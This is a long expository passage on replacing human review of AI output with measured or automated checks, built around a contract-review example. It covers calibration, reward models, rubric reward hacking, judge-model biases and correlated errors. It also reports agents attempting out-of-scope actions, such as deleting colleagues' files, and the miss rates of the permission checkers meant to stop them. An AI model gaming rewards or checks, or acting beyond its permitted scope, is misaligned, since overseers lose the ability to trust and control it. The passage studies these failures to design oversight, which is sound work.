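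Better predictions of error can still lead to a higher overall loss. Yu and colleagues compared a simple rule based on the predictor's own confidence with a second model that estimated the risk of error from six signals. The second model ranked the errors slightly better, but its loss was equivalent to 0.567 reviews a day, compared with 0.416 for the simple rule. It sent 44% of days to an expert, while the simple rule sent 31%. One likely reason is that the second model had to identify risks of around 1% after training on only 1,195 days. Across 12 predictors, each approach did better six times.

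### Calibration

A threshold of 0.94% is useful only if the system's probabilities are accurate. A system is calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate, so that it is right on 90% of the outputs to which it gives 90% confidence. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) advises organisations to check calibration before choosing a threshold.

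To run the check, the department would draw a random sample of verdicts and have senior lawyers determine the correct answers. An analyst would then sort the verdicts into bands by confidence and compare each band's average confidence with the share of its verdicts that were correct.

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, did this for mathematical research. They asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open problems in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The model gave a probability for each one and then attempted them all. The researchers excluded 13 problems, mostly because they had already been solved or had no clear answer, which left 87:

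| Stated chance of success | Problems | Average stated chance | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The model's stated probabilities add up to about 54 solved problems, but it solved nine. Expected calibration error, a common summary, is the average gap between the last two columns, weighted by the number of problems in each row. Here it is 51 percentage points. The Brier score, which doesn't require bands, is the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated probability of being right and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. The model scored 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by giving every problem a 50% chance.

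Yet the model's ranking was informative. It solved four of the 17 problems it gave itself at least a 75% chance of solving, and five of the other 70. A department with a fixed number of review hours could use such a ranking to decide which contracts to read first, though not the raw probabilities to decide how many were worth reading.

The experiment probably exaggerates the model's usual overconfidence. The model picked problems it predicted it would solve, so the selection favoured those whose difficulty it had underestimated. Nine successes, some of them on closely related problems, are also too few to assess the ranking precisely.

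Calibration varies from model to model. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, each with four options, and asked for a probability with every answer. Someone who guessed every time and always stated 25% would have a Brier score of 0.1875. Five models did worse. The two best scored 0.103, about the same as the one human volunteer. These scores reflect accuracy as well as calibration, so a model can improve its score just by getting more answers right.

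Calibration also varies from task to task. *BAS* (2026) found that large models' confidence was reliable on multiple-choice medical questions, but that even leading models were severely overconfident in harder settings. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether models could tell an author's age. For five of the six models, stated confidence gave no useful sign of which answers were right. That paper also cites evidence that training on rewards encourages overconfidence. The legal department therefore has to measure its own system's calibration on its own contracts rather than rely on results from a public test.

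If a system's scores rank answers well but misstate the chance that each is right, an analyst can easily correct them by fitting a curve to past results that converts each score into the success rate observed at that score. On Khaitan and colleagues' figures, a stated chance of about 80–89% would become roughly 38%, but that estimate rests on eight problems, far too few to rely on. The correction can't help if right and wrong answers get the same scores.

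Lonkar points out that confidence in a part of a document is no guide to the reliability of the whole. If the contract AI has a 99% chance of getting each of 20 terms right, and its errors are independent, it gets all 20 right only 82% of the time. The department also has to check many contracts to distinguish between error rates of around 1%. With 1,000 checked contracts and an error rate of 1%, the margin of error is about 0.6 percentage points, which is too large to reliably distinguish between the thresholds of 0.94% and 1.5%.

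### Auditing and altering the system

Someone has to do this measuring and act on the results. Grønsund and Aanestad (2020), in *Augmenting the algorithm*, followed that work for two years at an organisation in the international maritime trade. The organisation had introduced an algorithm to automate some of its data analysis and prediction. It then redivided the work between people and the algorithm several times, creating new roles and moving existing experts into new tasks.

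The new work consisted of auditing and altering. In auditing, people established the ground truth themselves and compared the algorithm's output with it. In altering, they changed the algorithm and how its data was collected. Changing how data is collected matters because some errors begin before the algorithm runs. If the contract AI keeps missing terms in side agreements, for example, giving it those agreements may work better than any change to the threshold or the model. Grønsund and Aanestad conclude that this human role helped the organisation keep the algorithm in line with the organisation's requirements and with changes in its environment.

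The study covers one organisation over two years, so it can't show how common this pattern is or whether the work is permanent. It also predates today's language models, which can do some of the auditing. But it is direct evidence that automating an analysis can create skilled work that nobody did before.

In *How AI Helps to Compile Human Intelligence*, Pieper and Gleasure (2025) found a similar pattern in medical imaging. They held 24 interviews about a Siemens Healthineers AI that looks for five common findings in chest X-rays. A group of 17 radiology sites in Germany used it in daily practice, and the developers reconfigured it twice a year to reflect new data and users' comments.

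An early version of the system was surprisingly bad at detecting a collapsed lung, which doctors find relatively easy. After long discussions with the radiologists, the developers discovered that the AI was mistaking the tubes used to treat a collapsed lung for part of the patient's body. They adjusted the algorithms, and false alarms fell. Such repairs generally meant relabelling cases, adding training data and retraining. A radiologist on the development team called the process "very tedious" and said it took "a lot of trial and error", partly because nobody could find the cause by looking inside the network.

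The developers also weighted the system toward false alarms over missed findings. This suited the internists and surgeons who used it at night, when no radiologist was available, because a false alarm usually led them to look again or order another test. It suited the radiologists less. One estimated that up to 80% of the AI's marks were on something harmless, but she felt obliged to look at each one. A more accurate model would have reduced this conflict between the two groups, but someone would still have had to decide whose time mattered more.

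In the maritime case, the organisation that used the algorithm also reorganised its own experts to improve it. At the German sites, radiologists noticed the errors but a supplier's developers had to fix them, so corrections depended on the two groups talking. Interviewees also told Pieper and Gleasure that non-specialists grew less critical of the AI as it improved, which could make its remaining mistakes more serious. Their evidence comes from interviews, and they did not measure changes in accuracy or scrutiny.

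Both cases support the view in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026) that organisations need to keep adapting an AI after introducing it, because markets, technology and legal requirements change.

### Automated search for settings

The choice of training settings has been automated the most. Engineers once chose a learning rate from experience, trained a model and tried again. In a classical automated search, they only list the settings and the range allowed for each. A program picks a combination, trains a model with it, measures the result on the validation set, and repeats these steps until the computing budget runs out. Bayesian optimisation, a widely used method, uses all the results so far to predict the most promising combination to try next.

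*Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) explains that a hyperparameter tuning program can only try the settings on its list. AI agents can go beyond such a list because they rewrite the training code. Garry's List's *Karpathy just turned one GPU into a research lab* describes autoresearch, a small example that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published. A person writes instructions in a plain text file. The agent then edits the code, trains a small language model for five minutes, checks the model's score, keeps or discards the change and starts again, all night if necessary.

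In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of loop on a larger scale, with agents carrying out 1,197 trials on three training tasks. No person chose, edited or repaired a trial once the search had begun. The system kept improvements from only 45 trials, but together these reduced one language model's prediction error by 0.81%, raised another's test score by 38.7% and cut an image classifier's training time by 4.59%. In the second task, an agent found that part of the code was running slowly, and later agents used the time saved by speeding it up to train on more text.

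The agents combined known techniques without inventing anything fundamentally new, and they don't always beat the older methods. *Agentic Search Spaces for Tabular Machine Learning* (2026) compared autoresearch with classical search on four datasets, giving each method 50 trials. Classical search did as well or better on three of them. The researchers ran autoresearch only once on each dataset because a run cost $20 to $50.

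*Athanor* (2026) gives agents still more freedom, letting them choose the training data, the method, the settings, the order of the stages and even the objective that the training program minimises. But the researchers supply the tests that determine which result counts as better. Ning and colleagues likewise decided beforehand what to measure, which files the agents could edit and which results to disqualify. They also kept the scoring code out of the agents' reach, so that an agent couldn't succeed by printing a better score.

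The choice of measure can matter more than the quality of the search. Suppose an automated search offers the legal department two versions of its AI:

| | Bad contracts accepted ($5,000 each) | Good contracts rejected ($200 each) | Total errors | Cost without review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current version | 150 | 250 | 400 | $800,000 |
| New version | 190 | 110 | 300 | $972,000 |

A search that minimises the number of errors will pick the new version because it makes a quarter fewer mistakes, even though it costs $172,000 more. A better search program would only find such versions faster. The department has to include the $5,000 and $200 figures in the measure that the search uses, and those figures are only as reliable as the department's judgement of what each mistake costs.

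### How adjustments go wrong

Tuning a system on its test set can make it look more accurate than it is. Suppose engineers try 20 versions of the contract AI on the same 500 test contracts and keep the best. If every version has a true error rate of 4% and they make their mistakes independently, the best will typically show an error rate of about 2.5% by luck. Real versions of one model make many of the same mistakes, which reduces the effect, but an automated search may try hundreds of versions, which increases it. In the autoresearch comparison on four datasets, improvements on the validation set did not consistently carry over to the test set. Lonkar's rule is to choose the threshold on one set of documents and evaluate it once on another. If no threshold meets the limits that managers agreed beforehand, the system isn't ready to run without review, and nobody should relax the limits to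 let it pass.

A sales manager complains that the AI keeps flagging a harmless renewal clause, so someone adds a line to the prompt telling it to stop. *Athanor* notes that a training change can improve one ability while weakening another, and a new line in a prompt can do the same. If the line fixes ten verdicts a month but makes 0.2% of the 9,600 correct ones wrong, it creates about 19 new errors. The sales manager sees only the improvement, so the department has to run a fixed set of past contracts through the system before and after every change to find the new errors.

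Unnoticed drift can begin with a change in the inputs, such as a supplier's new template. Yu and colleagues tested a safeguard against this that measures how far each case lies from the training data and sends unfamiliar ones to a person. When they moved their system from the Columbia River to ten other river stations, the safeguard flagged every case. Reviewing everything was the cheapest policy at eight of the ten, but this result assumes perfect reviewers with unlimited time.

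Checking the inputs can't detect a change in the right answer. If a court interprets an old clause differently, the contracts look the same as before and the AI's confidence stays high. An audit sample can reveal the change, but slowly. A random sample of 200 contracts costs $3,000 to check and would contain about eight errors at a 4% error rate, or about 12 at 6%. The count often varies that much by chance, so the department might need several months to be sure the rate had risen. During that time, the extra 200 errors a month would cost $400,000 without review, or $80,000 if attentive lawyers read everything. A lawyer who hears about the ruling can pull every contract with that clause the same day.

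Using reviewers' overrides as training labels can teach a model the wrong lesson, even when the reviewer was right. A lawyer might accept unlimited liability because the customer is too important to lose. If her department adds that decision to the training data without the reason, the next version may learn that unlimited liability is acceptable. Overrides also come only from contracts that the system sent to a person, so they leave out its confident mistakes, as active learning does.

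Lonkar proposes recording the reviewer's action, a code for the reason and any later correction. Evaluators should also distinguish between errors the reviewer fixed, errors she accepted, correct outputs she changed and cases she passed on. With this record, the department could train on overrides marked "the AI misread the clause" and leave out those marked "commercial exception". It would still need someone to recheck a sample of approvals, since a reviewer who missed an error would not have recorded it.

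## Replacing human labels and reviews with automated ones

The department can also use its record of what reviewers decided, and why, to automate their decisions. That would take five steps:

1. Lawyers approve or reject the contract AI's verdicts, as they do now.
2. The department stores each contract with its verdict and the lawyer's decision.
3. Developers train a second model to predict the decision from the contract and the verdict.
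4. They compare its predictions with decisions they kept out of the training data.
5. The second model starts approving and rejecting verdicts, and lawyers read only the ones it is unsure about.

The second model is then an automated checker, a program or model that accepts or rejects another system's output. If it imitated the lawyers perfectly, it would score 100% in step 4 and still let through the 80 errors a month that they miss. The department would discover this only by testing it on planted errors, as it tests its lawyers.

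### Reward models

Chatbot developers have followed these steps on a large scale. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and rank answers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. A contractor ranked between four and nine answers to the same request. Ranking nine answers yields 36 pairs, each with a preferred answer.

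OpenAI used these pairs to train a reward model. It gives each answer a score, *r*, and a formula turns two scores into the chance that a person would prefer answer A to answer B:

*P*(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(*r*(B) − *r*(A)))

Here exp(*x*) means *e* (about 2.72) raised to the power *x*. This is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes as simple and widely used.

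Suppose a lawyer compares two memos that the reward model scores at 2 and 1. The formula gives a 73% chance that she prefers the first. The chance depends only on the gap between the scores, so scores of 12 and 11 would also give 73%. It is 50% when the scores are equal and 95% when the gap is three.

Training reduces a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's choice. If the lawyer picks the first memo, the penalty is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If she picks the second, it is −ln 0.27, or 1.31, and the training program moves the scores closer together, perhaps to 1.8 and 1.3. The predicted chance that she prefers the first memo drops to 62%. After many thousands of comparisons, the reward model can score memos that no lawyer has read.

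In the last stage, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Contractors preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger.

Ouyang and colleagues also tested reward models on contractors who had not helped to train them, and the models correctly predicted these contractors' choices 69.6% of the time. Two contractors agreed 72.6% of the time, so a reward model predicted a contractor's choice almost as well as another contractor's choice would have. Neither number measures how often the contractors chose the better answer.

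Training also tends to find the reward model's weaknesses. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) warned that this kind of training encourages a model to exploit quirks in the labelling, and that an evaluation by the same labellers won't show whether it has. If the department's lawyers slightly favour long memos, the reward model will learn to reward length, and the language model will learn to write longer memos. The same lawyers may then report that the memos have improved. Ouyang and colleagues limited such effects by penalising text that strayed too far from what the model would have written before this stage.

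### AI feedback

Collecting tens of thousands of human comparisons is expensive, so developers began to have an AI make the comparisons instead. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic did this for harmlessness. They wrote roughly ten principles in plain English. In the first stage, a model answered harmful requests, criticised each answer using one of the principles and rewrote it. The researchers then trained the model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, the model produced pairs of answers, and an AI chose the one in each pair that better fitted a principle. The researchers trained the reward model on these choices for harmlessness and on human comparisons for helpfulness.

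Bai and colleagues wrote that they had chosen the principles in a "fairly ad hoc" way and that a larger group should redevelop them. They also warned that automating these decisions could make them harder to see. But anyone can read and dispute ten principles, which is not possible with the combined effect of tens of thousands of labels.

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) compared training on AI feedback with training on human feedback. People preferred summaries from a model trained on AI feedback to those from a baseline model 71% of the time, compared with 73% for a model trained on human feedback. When people compared summaries from the two trained models, their preferences split evenly. In a test of harmlessness, 88% of answers were judged harmless with AI feedback and 76% with human feedback. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much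 as human ones.

The experiment used summaries of online posts and ordinary chatbot conversations, so the results provide little evidence about contract law. It also relied on people to establish that AI feedback worked.

Lee and colleagues also pointed out that a reward model becomes outdated during training. It learns from the answers of an early version of the language model, and training makes later answers less and less like those. Instead of using a reward model, the researchers had a language model rate each new answer from 1 to 10 during training, which worked at least as well.

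AI feedback now covers more than harmlessness. In 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a long document, also called a constitution, that explains the values it wants its Claude models to have. Claude uses the document to write example conversations and answers and to rank possible answers, all of which Anthropic can use to train later versions. Anthropic's alignment researchers report that teaching a model the reasons for good behaviour as well as showing it demonstrations seems to work better than demonstrations alone.

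Human labels still have value even though AI labels are cheap. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical overview, examines how a rater's biases affect the model trained on its ratings. It describes work on combining many biased AI labels with a few good human ones.

### Answers that a program can check

When a task has a right answer, developers don't need human preferences to train a model. In training with verifiable rewards, a program rewards the model if its final answer matches a stored one or its code passes the tests. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) points out that this depends on having a ground truth to check against. The contract AI could learn to extract notice periods this way, because a program can compare "60 days" with a label, but a person would first have to read the contracts to create the labels.

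A reward for the final answer also does not depend on how the model reached it. Suppose the AI takes the 60 days from an old draft attached to the contract, and the signed version happens to have the same number. The AI gets the full reward, although its method will fail on the next contract. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* describes work that adds rubrics to penalise faulty steps that an answer check would miss.

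Rubrics can also provide a reward for memos and other work that has no single right answer. A language model decides whether each criterion is met, and a formula combines the decisions. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives one version:

reward = (weights of good features present + weights of bad features absent) / (sum of all weights)

The earlier rubric for a contract memo has weights of ten (noticing the data-breach exclusion), five (citing the clause) and minus ten (inventing a term). Their sizes add up to 25, which leads to these rewards:

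| Memo | Calculation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Notices the exclusion, cites the clause, invents nothing | (10 + 5 + 10) / 25 | 1.0 |
| Notices the exclusion, cites the clause, invents a term | (10 + 5) / 25 | 0.6 |
| Notices the exclusion, cites nothing, invents a term | 10 / 25 | 0.4 |
| Blank page | 10 / 25 | 0.4 |

A blank page scores 0.4 because it contains no invented terms. Lawyers may well agree that a blank page is no worse than the memo above it, but they should decide that before training starts.

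The automated part of this method is cheap. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a small training run in which the judge model's ratings cost about $12 in total. The run used 402 requests, each with about seven expert-curated criteria. The average score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, then declined. A check with a different judge model was inconclusive, so it is unclear how much of the gain would hold under another judge.

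### Proof checkers and software tests

The strictest automated checkers are proof checkers. Lean, the best known, began in 2013 as a Microsoft project for proving code correct, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026). Someone writes a statement and its proof in Lean's formal language. A small core program then accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules, regardless of whether an expert or an AI wrote it.

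People can therefore confirm a proof that they don't fully understand. Slides from Lean (2026) describe how a team led by Johan Commelin did this for a theorem by Peter Scholze, who still had some doubts about his own proof. AI has since taken over much of the writing of Lean proofs. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), describes in *Lean* how two mathematicians settled a problem with a $1,000 prize and used ChatGPT to write the Lean proof.

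In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-produced mathematics manuscripts and withdrew three the next day over a sign error, Retraction Watch reported. About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer could check, according to the Xena Project, a blog about computer-checked mathematics. If a paper's main theorem has passed such a check, people don't need to search its proof for sign errors.

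People still have to judge whether a formal statement matches what its author meant. In Lean's natural numbers, which have no negatives, 3 − 5 equals 0. Suppose a legal department wants proof that its software never sends a notice late, and someone defines "late" as having fewer than zero days left. If the number of days left is a natural number, it can never be below zero, so Lean will accept a proof that no notice is late even if every notice is sent late.

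A correct statement can also cover less than it seems to. De Moura reports that an AI converted zlib, a widely used compression library, to Lean and proved that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original, at every compression level, for any data smaller than one gibibyte. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the compressed file is smaller, so a program that stored the data unchanged could also satisfy it.

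The converted library also passed its test suite, which checks behaviour that the theorem leaves out. Software tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. They are easier to write than proofs but cover only those inputs.

Suppose an AI writes a program to calculate notice deadlines. The only test checks that if a contract ends on 31 December and requires 60 days' notice, the deadline is 1 November. A program that printed "1 November" for every contract would pass. More tests would catch that. But if some contracts count notice in working days and nobody thought of that, the program could pass a thousand tests and still get those contracts wrong. A formal proof that it always subtracts calendar days correctly wouldn't reveal the error either.

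### Judge models

Most knowledge work has no formal statement or complete set of tests to check it against, so organisations ask a language model to judge it. *Autonomous Research Agents* ranks the ways of checking a scientific claim by strength, with formal verifiers first, followed by tests and physical experiments. Model opinions and human judgement are both in the lowest group.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judge models, including the leading ones of April 2026, and collected about 541,000 judgements. On a popular set of comparisons between chatbot answers, the judges agreed with human experts 79% to 85% of the time. Corrected for chance, agreement was only 0.38 to 0.51 (Cohen's kappa).

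On a second set, where the labels recorded which answer was correct, kappa ranged from 0.27 to 0.88. One model came fifth on the first set and second to last on the other. A department that picks its judge from a public ranking may therefore choose one that judges contracts poorly.

Several biases make judge models less reliable:

A judge may favour an answer because of its position. Norman and colleagues found that the first answer's share of wins differed from half by 0.2 percentage points for the least biased judge and 19.2 for the most biased. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) had four judges choose between pairs of summaries and found that swapping the order reversed 24% to 53% of the verdicts. The two results are compatible, because a judge that wrongly favours the first answer in 100 pairs and the second in another 100 has no bias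 on average, even though the order decided 200 verdicts. Reversals are probably also more common when two answers are almost equally good.

**Length and style.** Norman and colleagues found almost no relation between an answer's length and the judge's verdict, although earlier studies had found that judges favoured long answers. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, always preferred the more elaborate of two answers with the same content, though it marked down obvious padding. The leading judges were close to neutral.

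*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) defines **self-preference** as a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs over those of other models. This bias matters most when an organisation uses the same model to write and to judge.

Repeating the test doesn't reveal these biases. Two of the judges that Norman and colleagues tested gave almost identical verdicts when they judged the same pairs again, but had some of the strongest position bias. It is more useful to show each pair in both orders and send the case to a person if the verdict changes.

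### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code's auto mode, the default on most plans since August 2026, is a large-scale case of a model taking over human approvals. A checker decides whether the agent may carry out an action. The engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from Anthropic, describes the original design:

1. Some actions go ahead without a check, such as reading files or editing them inside the project, where the user can undo the change.
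2. Other actions, such as running most commands, go to the checker. It makes a quick first decision and is set to block anything doubtful.
3. If the first decision is to block, the checker reasons about the action at greater length and decides again.
4. If the action stays blocked, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system turns to a person.

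The checker receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive but mistaken justification can't influence it. In Anthropic's tests, it did worse when it also received the agent's text and the results of earlier actions.

In an early test, the checker blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overreached. The quick first decision alone would have missed 6.6% of those cases but blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had approved. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

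Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic compared it with human review. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to work on coding tasks in a test environment. At some point in each session, the text of one approval request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, which never actually ran. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published enough numbers to work out the rest of this table:

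| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode's refusal rate didn't change. The testers' drop is stronger evidence of approval fatigue than a high approval rate, because they should have refused every one of these commands.

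Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result because it sells Claude Code. *Running auto mode in production*, also from Anthropic, advertises that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. The testers had no project of their own to protect, so they may have been more careless than developers at work, but they also knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. The comparison counts only dangerous commands, so a checker that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The 0.4% from the earlier test suggests that auto mode doesn't do that, but that figure comes from an earlier version and Anthropic's own staff.

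Even so, these doubts can't easily explain the gap between 13.6% and 89%. If real developers caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss more than half. The result applies to people who click through a stream of requests. Anthropic concedes in its engineering post that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully.

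The programmer Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but he points to the 11% that it misses and asks for more independent confirmation. Adding human review like the testers' would hardly help, because they refused only six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. Catching those six would raise the total caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The 11% is also a share, so the total harm depends on how much work the agents do. In this study, people missed dangerous commands about eight times as often as auto mode did. A company that switched to auto mode and then ran eight times as many agents on similar work would let through about as many dangerous commands as before.

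An independent test has since found much higher miss rates on a harder problem. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (2026), Yang, Zhou and colleagues gave three coding agents routine maintenance tasks and recorded their attempts to change things outside their permitted scope. Claude Code's checker approved 13 of 24 such attempts, or 54%. The checkers in Codex and Qwen Code approved 93% and 80%.

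The checkers missed out-of-scope actions mostly because they lacked information. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. In one task, the user asked for old files from a range of experiments to be deleted without saying whose, but only the user's own files were meant to be deleted. When the researchers added a sentence stating the limits, the checkers' miss rates on the same actions fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and the checkers also blocked fewer permitted actions. Using a stronger model without that sentence did not reliably help.

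It is debatable whether a checker that doesn't know a rule has made an error in breaking it, but the colleague loses files either way. Anthropic's study used commands that were clearly dangerous whatever the user wanted, while many of the actions in Yang and colleagues' tasks were wrong only because of what the user wanted. The agents themselves also behaved better when the limits were stated, and none of them tried to go outside the permitted scope in 384 new runs.

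### When two models make the same mistakes

A second model is useful as a checker only if it makes different mistakes from the first. It is doubtful that it will if both learned from similar text and human ratings. Both models might overlook a schedule at the back of a contract, for example, because such schedules were rare in their training data.

The effect can be large. Suppose the legal department has a second AI read all 10,000 contracts and decide whether each is acceptable. This AI is also wrong on 4% of them. When the two disagree, a lawyer reads the contract for $15 and always finds the right answer. When they agree, the verdict goes out. An error then gets through only if both models are wrong. If *e* is the error rate of each and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the chance of that is

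*e*² + ρ × *e* × (1 − *e*)

A correlation of 0 means the errors are independent, and a correlation of 1 means the models are wrong on exactly the same contracts.

For realistic values of ρ, *SynthAVE* (2026) measured the errors of AI judges that checked labels on products in online shops. The average correlation was 0.34 between models from different families and 0.53 within a family. If contracts were similar, the results would be:

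| Correlation | Contracts on which the models agree | Errors caught | Errors missed | Cost of lawyers and missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,232 | 384 | 16 | $43,520 |
| 0.34 | 9,494 | 253 | 147 | $301,590 |
| 0.53 | 9,640 | 180 | 220 | $445,400 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 0 | 400 | $800,000 |

If the two AIs made independent errors, the second would catch 96% of the first one's mistakes, and the total cost would be about a seventh of the $310,000 for having attentive lawyers read everything. The saving almost disappears if the errors have a correlation of 0.34, and at 0.53 the arrangement costs far more than the lawyers.

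In the second column, the models agree more often as the checking gets worse, so managers cannot take a high rate of agreement as proof that the verdicts are right.

Adding more models helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. He compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes, where *k* is the number of judges:

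effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

However many such judges vote, the result can't exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6. A majority vote of the nine was right 72.0% of the time, barely more often than the best single judge, at 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong on about one item in 11.

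These sentences are often ambiguous, and some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings that most people didn't share. Kohli adjusted for the difficulty of each item and still found most of the gap. More sophisticated ways of counting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap. *SynthAVE* is slightly more encouraging because its 21 judges together did better than any single judge, although they were worth only about 2.6 independent votes.

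People and models can also miss the same dangers. In Anthropic's study, the testers refused 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. If the testers' errors had been independent of auto mode's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands that got past it, but they refused six, probably because some commands looked harmless to both.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) proposes using disagreement between judge models as part of the training signal, so that scores they agree on count differently from scores they don't. But this would miss a bias that all the judges share, because it produces no disagreement. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) makes the same point about the usual safeguards, such as using several judges and reversing the order of the answers.

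Adding a checker that works differently probably helps more than adding a similar one. The *SynthAVE* results suggest that a model from a different family helps more than the same model with new instructions. A program that looks up every cited clause differs even more, because it doesn't predict text. A lawyer who negotiated the contract also has information that neither model received.

### What people still supply

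Automated checkers remove much of the case-by-case work but still depend on human decisions, such as which principles define what counts as good. Anthropic wrote Claude's constitution with advice from specialists in law, philosophy, theology and psychology, and also asked earlier Claude models for comments. The legal department's equivalent might be a page listing which risks the company accepts and who can make an exception.

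Principles have to become specifications before a checker can apply them. For example, the principle "protect the company from large losses" could become "reject any contract without a liability cap unless the finance director has approved it", which a model can check. The sentences that Yang and colleagues added were specifications of this sort. They took little effort to write, but only someone who knew the purpose of the task could have supplied them.

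Developers also need test cases with known answers, and these go out of date. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak describe a similar checker for the coding tool Cursor. Their team collected 6,122 labelled actions from about 12 hours of its own developers' work and added artificial examples of rare, serious mistakes. Whenever the team changed its policy on what to block, it had to revise the labels to avoid testing the checker against outdated rules.

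Finally, people settle disputed cases. In the example above, two models from different families would send 506 contracts a month to a lawyer, about a twentieth of the total. The lawyer's decisions can also show where a specification is unclear. Gomes and McPeak ran the same case through their checker repeatedly, and if the case passed six times and failed four, they usually concluded that the policy or the instructions needed more detail.

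An AI can draft all of these, and some developers already let it. But a model that doesn't account for working days when it writes the deadline program may well leave them out of the tests too.

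## Deciding when human review can stop

The legal department can now measure its lawyers' catch rate, calculate which contracts are worth a lawyer's time and add an automated checker. It still has to decide when a group of contracts can go out without a lawyer reading them. Ending human review in stages is safer than ending it all at once, because each stage provides evidence for deciding on the next and can be reversed.

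### Withdrawing people in stages

1. Managers define the task and its worst error. An uncaught error costs $2,000 on average, but an average can hide one that would ruin the company. If a type of contract could contain such an error, it stays with the lawyers.
2. The AI runs unseen beside people. Lawyers decide each contract without seeing the AI's verdict, and a senior lawyer settles the cases where the two differ. She also rechecks some where they agree, since both can be wrong.
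3. The AI acts on easy cases, such as low-value contracts on a familiar template. Lawyers still read every one, but afterwards, while the department can recall a bad verdict.
4. Once enough of these checks have come back clean, an audit sample replaces full review of the easy cases.
5. Before that happens, managers write down what will restore full review. Examples are a set number of errors in a month's sample, a new version of the model or a court ruling on a common clause.
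6. The department keeps enough practised lawyers to take the work back.

It can then repeat the steps with a harder group of contracts.

Public measures of AI progress are a poor substitute for this procedure. The best known, from the evaluator METR, gives the length of task that AI systems complete half the time. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) point out that unsupervised work needs near-perfect reliability, which AI reaches only on far shorter tasks. As a rough illustration, suppose the risk of failure is the same in every minute of a task. A system that completes half of its eight-hour tasks would then complete 99% of tasks that take about seven minutes.

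### The rule of three

Suppose lawyers check *n* randomly chosen verdicts and find nothing wrong. The AI may still make errors that the sample missed by luck. If its true error rate is *p*, and the lawyers recognise every error they see, the chance of a clean sample is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still plausible, set that chance at 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

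*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

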